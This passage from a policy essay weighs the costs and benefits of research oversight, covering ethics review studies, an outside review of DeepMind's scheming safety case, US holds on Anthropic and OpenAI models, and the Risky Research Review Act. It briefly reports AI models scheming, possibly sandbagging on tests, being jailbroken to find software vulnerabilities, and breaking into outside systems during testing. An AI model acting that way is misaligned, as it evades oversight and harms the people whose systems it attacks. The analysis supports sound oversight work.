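In 26 of the 35 proposals, the panel found a risk that the researchers had missed, but it suggested a specific way to reduce a risk in only six. One medical researcher complained that the panel hadn't helped with the hard part, which was deciding how much an ethical concern mattered.

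### Did the projects change?

In a survey of the researchers with smaller grants, 58 percent of those who replied said the review had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, and the journal version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a range of 37 to 77 percent. A third of the projects didn't reply. The researchers who did may have wanted to please an institute that could fund them again, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The survey also had no comparison group of similar projects without a review.

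The interviews are more informative than the survey. Of 16 researchers, four could name something specific they had changed, and one of these was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six were at too early a stage to say but expected some effect. Five reported no change, and the last had already collected the data the panel was worried about.

The review does not seem to have burdened the researchers much. One engineer described a team sitting down for two hours to think of ways its technology could be misused. Everyone surveyed was willing to go through the process again, but 37 percent of those whose proposals had passed the first time would do so only if they had to. Some of them would therefore have skipped a voluntary review.

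The scheme has since grown to cover more than 160 proposals and $67 million of research, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation. Deliberate misuse was a concern in 61 percent of projects. One team was developing a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while filling in the form that somebody could use it to find poisons. The panel thought the team's first precautions were too weak. The researchers then consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel, which began writing its own guidance for biomedical AI. An ordinary IRB would probably never have seen the project. The letter gives no newer figure for how many projects changed.

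Other organisations have similar arrangements. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists review bodies at Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts*, the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme gave every proposal in line for funding an ethics review. This process covered far more projects than Stanford's review, in every field of science. None of these organisations seems to have published a measurement of how much its reviews change AI research.

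### What researchers do after the reviewers have gone

AI conferences provide evidence that doesn't depend on researchers' self-reports. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, can flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the conference publishes reviews even for papers it rejects. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 1,857 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn, traced 446 of them to a later public version, and checked whether that version addressed the concern.

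Authors had changed nothing relevant in 217 cases. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on possible harms. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases, or 17 percent, for example by removing personal identifiers from the data or restricting who could download it. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. Reviewers at the next conference would not necessarily know that the paper had been flagged.

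This figure and Stanford's 58 percent measure different things. A Stanford researcher could report an influence without naming any change. Four of the 16 did name one, a share not far from 17 percent. The conference figure also probably understates the effect of flags, because it leaves out flagged papers that the conference accepted and projects that the authors abandoned, and because some flags must have been mistaken. In most of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern.

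Stanford's panel also reviews research at the planning stage, while a conference reviewer reads a finished paper, when changing the data might mean repeating a year of work. Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend an earlier ethics review, and want authors to disclose previous flags when they resubmit. Only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to be interviewed, so authors' reasons for ignoring flags are much less certain than the fact that they ignore them.

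### Outsiders examine a safety case

Companies that build frontier models sometimes write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. To do so, the model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model did not meet this standard.

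*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports what six outsiders found when they reviewed the safety case. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The update had privileged access, and the usual checks failed.

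That is a good objection, but the reviewers' other example is weaker. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The reviewers had defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, so the loss wasn't severe by their own financial standard.

They also found that the safety case never defined severe harm or explained what "internal deployment" covered. A model that a few researchers use poses a different risk from one available to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They judged that the tests were only weak evidence that the model would lack these abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. DeepMind had acknowledged some of the weaknesses itself.

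The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in total. Working full time, they could have finished in about three weeks. They had little contact with DeepMind and spent some of their time reconstructing information that the company may already have had. They say that with closer contact they could have sent the document back early and asked for what was missing.

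This is cheap compared with developing a frontier model. But the review came out in April 2026, ten months after DeepMind described the model, and it isn't clear that the company had used the safety case to decide anything. The review helped critics of the safety case more than it improved the model. A review with legal force could have required answers before Google's staff started using the model.

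### What the June 2026 interventions cost

The American government's interventions in June 2026 held up Anthropic's models for 19 days and OpenAI's for 12. Officials acted against Anthropic after Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, withdrawing Fable prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in reporting this result, but outsiders could check it by running the same test.

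Fable was slightly less useful when customers got it back, because Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more of the harmless requests made during ordinary programming. CyberScoop reports that the filter, meant to stop hackers, will probably make Fable harder to use for defending computer systems. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the controls could also affect companies whose foreign staff used internal tools built on a restricted model. Nobody seems to have published figures for lost customers or revenue.

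A 2023 ban in Italy gives some idea of the disruption. That spring, the country's data protection authority caused OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of programmers in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, compared with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe, and then recovered. More Italians also started using tools to bypass internet blocks. Fable's users could switch to another model without such tools, so most of them probably adapted quickly too. But businesses relied on AI much more in 2026 than in 2023, and replacing a model inside an automated system takes longer than opening a different chatbot.

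The effect on research is harder to see. The order covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Claude does a large share of the company's research, so a long ban could have slowed that work considerably, but the 19-day ban probably had little effect. Anthropic also promised to create teams for joint security research with the government and give it a significant amount of computing power. The company could have used these resources for its own projects, although the public may well be better off. Neither company is known to have cancelled a training run.

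### Forecasts and measurements from Europe

Wernick and Meding expect the EU's AI Act to burden university researchers who lose its research exemptions. These researchers would have the same duties as Google or Meta, without the time, money or expertise to carry them out. The draft code for general-purpose models alone was about 50 pages long. The Act could also burden researchers outside Europe, because it applies to anyone who places a system on the European market, and the International Conference on Machine Learning requires its authors to comply.

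Wernick and Meding base their forecast on a reading of the law, and don't estimate how many papers the Act would affect or how many hours compliance would take. They note that the European Commission didn't examine the effect on academic research when it proposed the Act. The high-risk duties haven't begun, so nobody can have measured their effect yet. Researchers could establish a baseline now by counting the models that European and American universities publish.

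Economists have measured the effects of an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so some of the apps that were never released would probably have been very popular. Using an economic model, Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the value consumers get from apps by about a third. That estimate is less certain than the fall in new apps because it depends on the model's assumptions.

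Mert Demirer and colleagues found from a large cloud computing provider's records that, two years after the GDPR took effect, European companies were storing 26 percent less data and using 15 percent less computing than comparable American ones. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after enforcement began. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which left Google and Facebook with a larger share. Most of this change had faded by the end of the year.

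These are large effects, but the GDPR isn't a form of research review. It imposes continuing duties on almost everyone who handles personal data, including a student who sells a torch app, rather than requiring a committee to approve each project before it starts. It also has special provisions for research. The studies don't count privacy as a benefit, though many people would consider it a success if an app disappeared because it could no longer sell its users' locations.

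The GDPR evidence therefore supports Wernick and Meding's concern that students and small laboratories might stop publishing models if the duties are broad and the fines large. It is much less relevant to a review that covers only a few companies with thousands of staff.

### The arguments over pre-approval

The American debate is mostly about whether companies should need permission to release a model, but much of it also applies to permission to train one. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Center for Data Innovation), Castro points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while companies develop AI models in months. The June delays were far shorter, but officials were dealing with two famous companies whose customers were waiting. A permanent agency with a queue would probably be slower. The DeepMind review suggests that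 a few weeks of full-time work is enough to examine one document usefully, though several rounds of questions would take longer.

Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that established companies can absorb the cost of approval more easily than start-ups. The GDPR studies support this for a rule that covers every company. The difference matters less if the rule has a high threshold. The FRONTIER bill would require only the very largest developers to undergo continuous outside assessment, and four person-months of review would be a very small burden for them.

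Lyons also argues that certification would create a false sense of security. Scientists can measure a drug's risks fairly well because its chemistry is fixed, but even developers can't predict everything a language model will do. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. The DeepMind reviewers partly agree, since they think tests of a model's behaviour can't by themselves justify a high-risk use. Yet they found a serious gap in the company's argument, which suggests that reviewers may be able to show a developer hasn't proved its model safe even when they can't prove whether it is.

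As Lyons points out, companies have good reasons to police themselves, and Anthropic held back its Mythos model without any mandate. But a company can only act on problems it notices. Anthropic's models had already broken into outside systems during tests, and the company learned of it months later. Self-policing also would not restrain reckless developers, a concern raised in Just Security. There is little evidence on how often this would matter, because the major American developers have mostly cooperated with government testing so far.

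Just Security's proposed mandatory test of hacking ability would have been useful in June. If officials had compared Fable with models already on the market, they could have found out fairly quickly whether it gave attackers anything new.

Of the critics' fears, political abuse has the most support from recent events. Castro warned that once companies need permission, technical decisions become political. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one party's national committee early access to the best model before an election. The government restricted Fable while fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon dispute. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) says officials relied on verbal evidence and produced no expert report. This is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it.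 OpenAI also had to wait, even though it had signed a contract with the Pentagon, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

All this happened without a pre-approval law, so rejecting such a law would not remove the danger. Londoño dislikes drug-style approval but thinks the informal system may be worse, because a formal agency must give reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to set limits by statute. The Center for American Progress, which takes the opposite position in most arguments about regulation, wants a statute too, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic has also asked for strong rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

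Londoño and the Center for American Progress would disagree about what the law should contain. Londoño's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) favours light regulation, while the Center wants Congress to consider a clear power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. A statute would give companies only partial protection, since even the FDA, in Londoño's view, has sometimes delayed drugs for political reasons. Still, a company that can read the standard and go to court is better placed than Anthropic was in June.

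### Would AI work move abroad?

Castro argues that strict American rules would burden American companies while foreign ones carried on. Stem cell research moved towards places that would fund it, but frontier AI developers also need data centres that cost billions of dollars and take years to build. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 percent. Their data covered only a fraction of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain.

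A company that left America to avoid review would have few places to go. Most of the best AI chips are American designs, and the government can restrict their export. Congress could also apply a rule to American companies wherever they train their models. Other countries have less power over companies that leave. If Britain alone imposed a strict review of training runs, a company could move them to America fairly easily.

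Small experiments and researchers can move much more easily. A researcher can rent eight chips almost anywhere, and the think tank MacroPolo found that well over half of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees abroad. A rule that bars foreigners from a company's best model, as the June order did, gives many of them a direct reason to leave, and a stronger one than a review that treats all staff alike would.

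Rules on products apply wherever the developer is based, so moving a laboratory out of Europe doesn't exempt a company from the AI Act if it still sells there. The company may instead delay or skip a European release. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next image-and-text models from the EU because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. That decision denied European users access to the models but didn't require Meta to move any research.

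Foreign rivals could also catch up while American developers wait for review, even if no one moves abroad. If the Americans were six months ahead, a three-week review before each release would use up little of that lead, particularly since a company can work on its next model in the meantime. A three-month review before each major training run could use up half the lead the first time, unless the company applied early enough to prepare for the run while it waited.

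## Which forms of review cost least for the safety they give?

Suppose a government is considering 1,000 projects on microbes. Ten of them are dangerous, and the other 990 pose almost no danger. As in the earlier pandemic example, each dangerous project has an expected harm of $2 million. A full review costs $110,000 in paperwork, delay and lost research, and removes 30 percent of the harm.

The government could closely review every project, or it could use tiered review and pay an expert $2,000 per project to decide which ones need a closer look.

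| What the government does | Full reviews | Cost | Harm averted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every project | 1,000 | $110 million | $6 million | Loses $104 million |
| Screens, and finds nine of the ten dangerous projects | 9 | $3.0 million | $5.4 million | Gains $2.4 million |
| Does the same, but also flags 20 harmless projects | 29 | $5.2 million | $5.4 million | Gains $0.2 million |
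| Does the same, but also flags 50 harmless projects | 59 | $8.5 million | $5.4 million | Loses $3.1 million |

Screening projects is much better than reviewing all of them, but it barely pays for itself unless the expert correctly clears at least 98 percent of the harmless ones. An expert who found all ten dangerous projects but also flagged a tenth of the harmless ones would leave the public about $8 million worse off. At these figures, missing one dangerous project is only as bad as four or five false alarms.

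If the potential harm were larger, the expert should flag anything doubtful. Suppose each dangerous project had a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion pandemic. Its expected harm would be $200 million, and missing it would be as bad as about 545 false alarms. Even then, reviewing every project to find the tenth dangerous one would cost another $107 million and avert only $60 million of expected harm. A second expert could instead screen the 971 projects the first had cleared, which would cost about $4 million, including the cost of 20 more false alarms.

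The best objection to tiered review is that its safety depends on the initial screen, which can miss a dangerous project that looks harmless on paper. If the law punishes screeners only for missing dangerous projects, they will also flag many harmless ones. That penalty makes sense for pandemic research but is bad policy for nearly all other research.

### Lists and judgement

Screening research against a list of dangerous organisms takes the least effort, since anyone can check the list in a minute. Wolinetz (2024), who used to run science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* that experts argued for years about which dual-use research needed oversight. Every definition either caught too many low-risk studies or missed some that might be dangerous. The government settled on a list of 15 select agents and seven kinds of experiment,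 and a project needed review only if it involved both a listed agent and a listed kind of experiment.

The policy covered only fifteen agents, so anyone working with a different one could ignore it. Wolinetz calls this an opportunity for "checkbox compliance", but she also thinks the policy made scientists and universities more aware of the dangers of experiments, which decades of debate had not done.

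Lists also go out of date. The government took 10 years to modernise its oversight of dual-use research and 13 to update its guidance on gene synthesis, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, a set of recommendations to Congress. The danger an organism poses can change much faster. Wolinetz points out that once COVID-19 was widespread, it would have made no sense to confine research on the virus to the highest-security laboratories, because far fewer scientists could then have worked on vaccines.

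The July 2026 policy relies instead on judging the likely consequences, which can catch a new danger but will probably produce more false alarms.

A list of safe experiments might help more than another list of dangerous ones. If officials agreed that half of the 1,000 projects in the example were of a plainly harmless kind, they would save $1 million on screening and avoid false alarms among those 500. Experts could then concentrate on the projects that neither list covers.

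### Who should decide?

A local committee knows the laboratory and can easily inspect it in person. But local committees can be inconsistent, as when the 43 clinics gave such different verdicts on one harmless study. Wolinetz adds that the work of biosafety committees depends heavily on how much money their institution gives them. The institution also has a conflict of interest, because it wants the grant. A national body should be more consistent and can afford to hire rare specialists, though it is slower and reviews only what others send it.

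These strengths combine fairly well if local committees screen research and a national body judges the few hard cases. The United States has tried this, and the dispute is now mostly about whether the national reviewers should work for the agencies that fund the research.

Keeping reviews close to the funder is practical because officials who review a proposal before awarding the money can reject the proposal or write safety measures into the grant. Wolinetz thinks the health department's old review of pandemic pathogens was rigorous but secret, because grant applications are confidential. She suggests publishing a review committee's proceedings as soon as the agency has decided whether to fund the project.

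The case for outside reviewers is that a funder already has money and reputation at stake in the field. *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that final approval should pass from NIH to an independent commission with no agency bias or private financial interest.

### The Risky Research Review Act

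The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill from Republican Rand Paul and Democrat Gary Peters, would create such a commission, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. The board would be an independent agency, and its decisions would bind every federal agency that funds biology research.

The president would appoint nine members: a director, five life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. None could have been a federal employee in the previous three years, and the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The board could have up to 25 staff and a budget of up to $30 million a year.

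Applicants for life-science funding would state, under penalty of perjury, whether their research was high-risk. Research would count as high-risk if it might make certain dangerous pathogens more transmissible or virulent, or if it involved other dual-use experiments on them, such as helping them resist drugs. The funding agency would check every answer, including "no" answers, and notify the board at least 30 days before making any life-science award.

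The board would have 120 days to decide by majority vote whether the agency could fund a high-risk project. It would weigh the project's dangers against its benefits and ask whether a safer method could produce the same benefits. It would also set minimum standards for containment, security and staff vetting. If a funded project unexpectedly became risky, the researcher would have to pause it within 24 hours and tell the agency within five days.

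Several of the board's other powers are more controversial. The board could choose to review any proposed life-science project, even one that nobody considered high-risk, and the agency could not fund it until the board decided. A majority of members could add new pathogens and types of research to the definition. The board could also suspend existing grants and audit old ones.

The sponsors present the bill as a response to COVID-19. In *Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (2025), published by his Senate office, Paul says the bill would keep decisions "free from financial motives". Peters says independent oversight would keep research "effective, innovative, and safe". Morgan Griffith, who introduced the House version, argues that NIH has shown it can't review risky applications properly, and cites NIH's grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that funded coronavirus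 research in Wuhan.

*A Risky Review of Research* (Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz, 2024) explains that NIH had decided the Wuhan work fell outside the national review policy. Whether or not NIH was right, this supports the sponsors on one important point, that the old national reviewers, however strict, couldn't review a project unless the funder sent it to them. They considered only four. An independent board that waited for referrals would have the same weakness, so it needs some power to find cases itself.

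### The critics' case

Koblentz and colleagues are biosecurity specialists who have proposed a national biosafety agency, so their opposition to the bill is not an objection to oversight in general. They wrote about a 2024 version and approved of some of its changes, such as adding a biosafety expert to the board. The 2025 bill keeps the provisions they disliked most.

The critics' main objection is that the board could veto any federally funded life-science research, a field on which agencies spent $42.5 billion in 2020. They also expect delays for ordinary projects, because agencies would have to certify each one as harmless. An official who knowingly certified a false answer would permanently lose any security clearance, but nobody would face a penalty for sending the board a harmless project. Koblentz and colleagues warn that applicants and agencies might therefore label too much research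 as high-risk. In the example of 1,000 projects, 22 false alarms would cancel the benefit of screening.

They also fear political interference. Two congressional committees could see all the board's records, and the board would have to answer any member of Congress within 30 days. The board could also widen its own powers without an explicit duty to consult the public. To avoid this, scientists might turn to private or foreign funders with little oversight, which could make the research more dangerous.

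Two of the criticisms seem overstated, at least for the 2025 bill. Koblentz and colleagues add the 30 days' notice to the 120 days for review and get a delay of up to 150 days, but the 120 days start when the board receives the notice, so the two periods overlap. They also worry that conflict-of-interest rules would keep experienced scientists off the board. No one who had taken part in federally funded high-risk research in the previous three years could be director, but other members would have to disclose such work and might only have to withdraw from certain cases.

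The objection to the unlimited veto is much stronger. A narrower power would deal with the problem the sponsors identified. For example, the bill could let the board call in a project only during the 30-day notice period and with written reasons to think the agency had misclassified the project.

The bill also has a gap in its timetable. The ban on funding high-risk research without the board's approval would start 180 days after the bill became law, but the board couldn't approve anything until day 270. For the three months in between, no agency could fund such research, however valuable. The emergency procedure wouldn't be available either, because it is in the same section as the board's power to approve research. Congress could fix this by changing one of the two start dates.

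The budget makes accurate screening even more important. If the board judged 100 projects a year, its $30 million would add $300,000 to the $110,000 cost of each review. On the example's figures, the board would cost more than it saved if about a third of its cases were harmless. For research with anywhere near a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting a pandemic, the board would be worth far more than $30 million a year.

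The Senate's homeland security committee approved the bill by 11 votes to two in July 2025. Two Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Andy Kim, voted against it, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate without amendment in September 2025, and the legislation tracker Modern Action lists it as still waiting for floor action. The House version seems to have stalled, since the American Institute of Physics' FYI tracking page, *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*, records no action after its introduction. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

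The July 2026 policy orders the creation of a single national review body, which is part of what the sponsors wanted. But that body can only advise the agencies, and a later president could abolish it without Congress's approval.

### When the reviewer is late

A deadline for review does little good unless something happens when it passes. Under the Risky Research Review Act, a failure to decide would amount to a refusal, because no agency could fund high-risk research without the board's approval. In an emergency, though, the agency could fund the work temporarily if the board hadn't decided within 15 days. In American drug trials, by contrast, a company may start 30 days after filing its application unless the FDA objects.

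If projects are approved automatically when a reviewer misses the deadline, an overworked reviewer may let a dangerous one through unread. Automatic refusal instead penalizes the researcher for the reviewer's delay and leaves no decision to appeal. The right choice depends on what share of late cases are dangerous. In the earlier example, a three-month delay costs $50,000, while a dangerous project that escapes review causes the public $600,000 in harm that review would have averted. If a late review needs three more months, waiting is worthwhile only if more than one in 12 overdue projects is dangerous. Approval could therefore be automatic for routine changes to projects that reviewers have already passed, and refusal automatic for the few cases an expert has flagged.

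OpenAI proposed a rule of this sort for AI in June 2026. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished in time. Khan (2026), who examines the proposal line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity to keep up. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

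The lapse protects developers from the worst kind of delay, and would do little harm if the centre had enough staff. It may not need very many. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took four person-months. If five companies each released six major models a year, reviewing every model at that length would take 120 person-months, or a year's work for ten people. The centre would need more staff to run tests, and in case several companies released models in the same week, but this is still a small expense for a government.

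Khan raises the harder problem that there are no agreed methods for measuring some of the dangers the centre would test for, such as loss of control over a model. Hiring more staff wouldn't solve this. Without a method, an evaluator would miss every deadline, and mandatory evaluation would become a short wait before release. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state AI laws, so Congress could remove working rules before the new ones could function.

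Letting a review lapse at its deadline also rewards a developer for handing over information slowly, so the review period should start only when the evaluator has the model and the documents it needs. It would be sensible to let reviews lapse for models that resemble those already on sale, but not for a model that early tests suggest is much more dangerous. These rules concern release, but the same reasoning would apply to approving a large training run.

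### Licensing the laboratory

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology recommends that Congress consider putting biosafety and biosecurity under a single body in the Department of Commerce. The body would take over the select agent programme, enforce the screening of gene orders, license every laboratory at the two highest biosafety levels, and accredit safety staff.

Licensing laboratories can be cheaper than approving projects. Suppose the ten dangerous projects and many of the harmless ones take place in 40 laboratories, and a licence costs each laboratory $50,000 a year in inspections and paperwork, or $2 million a year in total. For projects that last a year, licensing pays for itself if it prevents 10 percent of the $20 million in expected harm. That seems achievable, because inspectors can do a lot to prevent the procedural errors that caused most known escapes. But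 an excellent laboratory can still plan an experiment that nobody should do, so licensing can replace review of most projects, though not of the most dangerous ones.

The Commission also describes duplicate inspections that add no safety. Several agencies inspect the same laboratories on different schedules, look at the same things and ask the same questions. Combining the inspections would save staff time without weakening any rules.

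Besides enforcing rules, the new body would pay for research on safer methods, let companies try out new safeguards in a controlled setting, and help biosafety officers with projects that don't fit existing policies. The Commission chose Commerce partly because the department has a culture of promoting innovation. The best objection to the plan is that an agency that promotes an industry may be reluctant to restrain it. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s largely because the same officials were promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety.

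### Controlling a material

Controls on materials can burden research even less, because a supplier can check an order automatically and most scientists will hardly notice. The new American screening rules for synthetic DNA work this way. According to the Commission, the gene synthesis industry itself wants a standard that the government can enforce.

Screening is good at keeping dangerous sequences from people with no legitimate reason to have them, but it can't stop a legitimate customer from planning a reckless experiment or altering a pathogen they already have.

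Data can play a similar role for AI models that design biological molecules. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* suggests that officials decide which sensitive biological datasets should be open only to approved users. This would not affect most AI researchers, because they don't need data on how pathogens spread. But officials would have to restrict access early, because nobody can recall a dataset after people have copied it.

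### Liability and insurance

A government could also skip prior review and make researchers pay for any harm they cause. A careful laboratory would then face no paperwork or delay. This works well for moderate accidents. For the earlier project whose worst accident would do $10 million of damage, prior review cost $110,000 and averted $6 of expected harm, so relying on the courts is clearly better.

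Legal liability fails to deter catastrophes because no laboratory could pay for the damage. Suppose a laboratory worth $50 million has a 2 in a million chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $2 million, but the laboratory can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $100. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it almost no reason to buy better equipment.

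Compulsory insurance helps a little. An insurer that had to cover $1 billion of damage would charge at least $2,000 for this risk, and might inspect the laboratory or offer a discount for better precautions. But the premium would reflect only a thousandth of the expected harm. The insurer would also struggle to set a price because it has no record of past pandemics from laboratories. American nuclear power companies must carry insurance and share the cost of a serious accident up to a legal cap, but they still need a government licence.

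OpenAI's proposal includes liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. Khan thinks the company's other proposals would depend on liability for much of their effect, but notes that OpenAI states it only as a general principle. Courts would need to know what counts as severe harm and how careful a developer has to be. An injured person would also have to prove which model or laboratory was responsible, which could be very hard after an epidemic.

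### What a regime should record

The Commission says that because the government doesn't routinely evaluate its existing tools, the country "does not know how much innovation is lost" or how much safety it gains. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, add that some past rules would not have prevented the incidents that led to them. The bill they support, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would give the White House 90 days to assess how well current oversight works. Officials could list the rules and ask people about them in that time, but they couldn't measure effects that nobody has recorded.

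A few records would make most of the disputed questions easier to answer.

| Record | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Every project screened, including those cleared | To count false alarms and the time spent on harmless work |
| The date of each step, starting with the first draft | To tell whether the researcher, university or reviewer caused a delay |
| The plan before and after review | To find out what reviewers changed |
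| What became of refused and withdrawn projects | To learn whether they stopped, moved abroad or found private money |
| Accidents and near misses, with the hours worked | To calculate accident rates |

The accident record will be useful only if people report honestly. Wolinetz and the Commission both want a system in which laboratories can report mistakes without punishment. Wolinetz compares it to the system airlines use to share safety data, and would include private laboratories.

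Before deciding on a project, reviewers should also write down how likely they think each outcome is. Pandemics are too rare to test such forecasts, but outcomes like drug resistance are common enough. If reviewers gave each of 50 approved projects a 10 percent chance of producing a resistant microbe and 20 of them did, they would know they had been far too optimistic.

Missed dangers are the hardest errors to count, because a random audit of the 971 projects the expert clears would probably miss the one that is dangerous. Officials could learn more by giving the expert 30 invented dangerous proposals, a test they could also give an ethics board. If the expert caught 27, the true detection rate would probably lie between 73 and 98 percent. The range is wide, but nobody has any such figure for the screening of American pathogen research.

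A government could also introduce a new requirement in stages, with a third of universities, chosen at random, starting at once, another third after six months and the rest after a year. It could then compare their applications, delays and accidents. It shouldn't do this with experiments that could cause a pandemic, because the last group would go unreviewed for a year. But it could safely do it for routine projects, which account for most of the paperwork.
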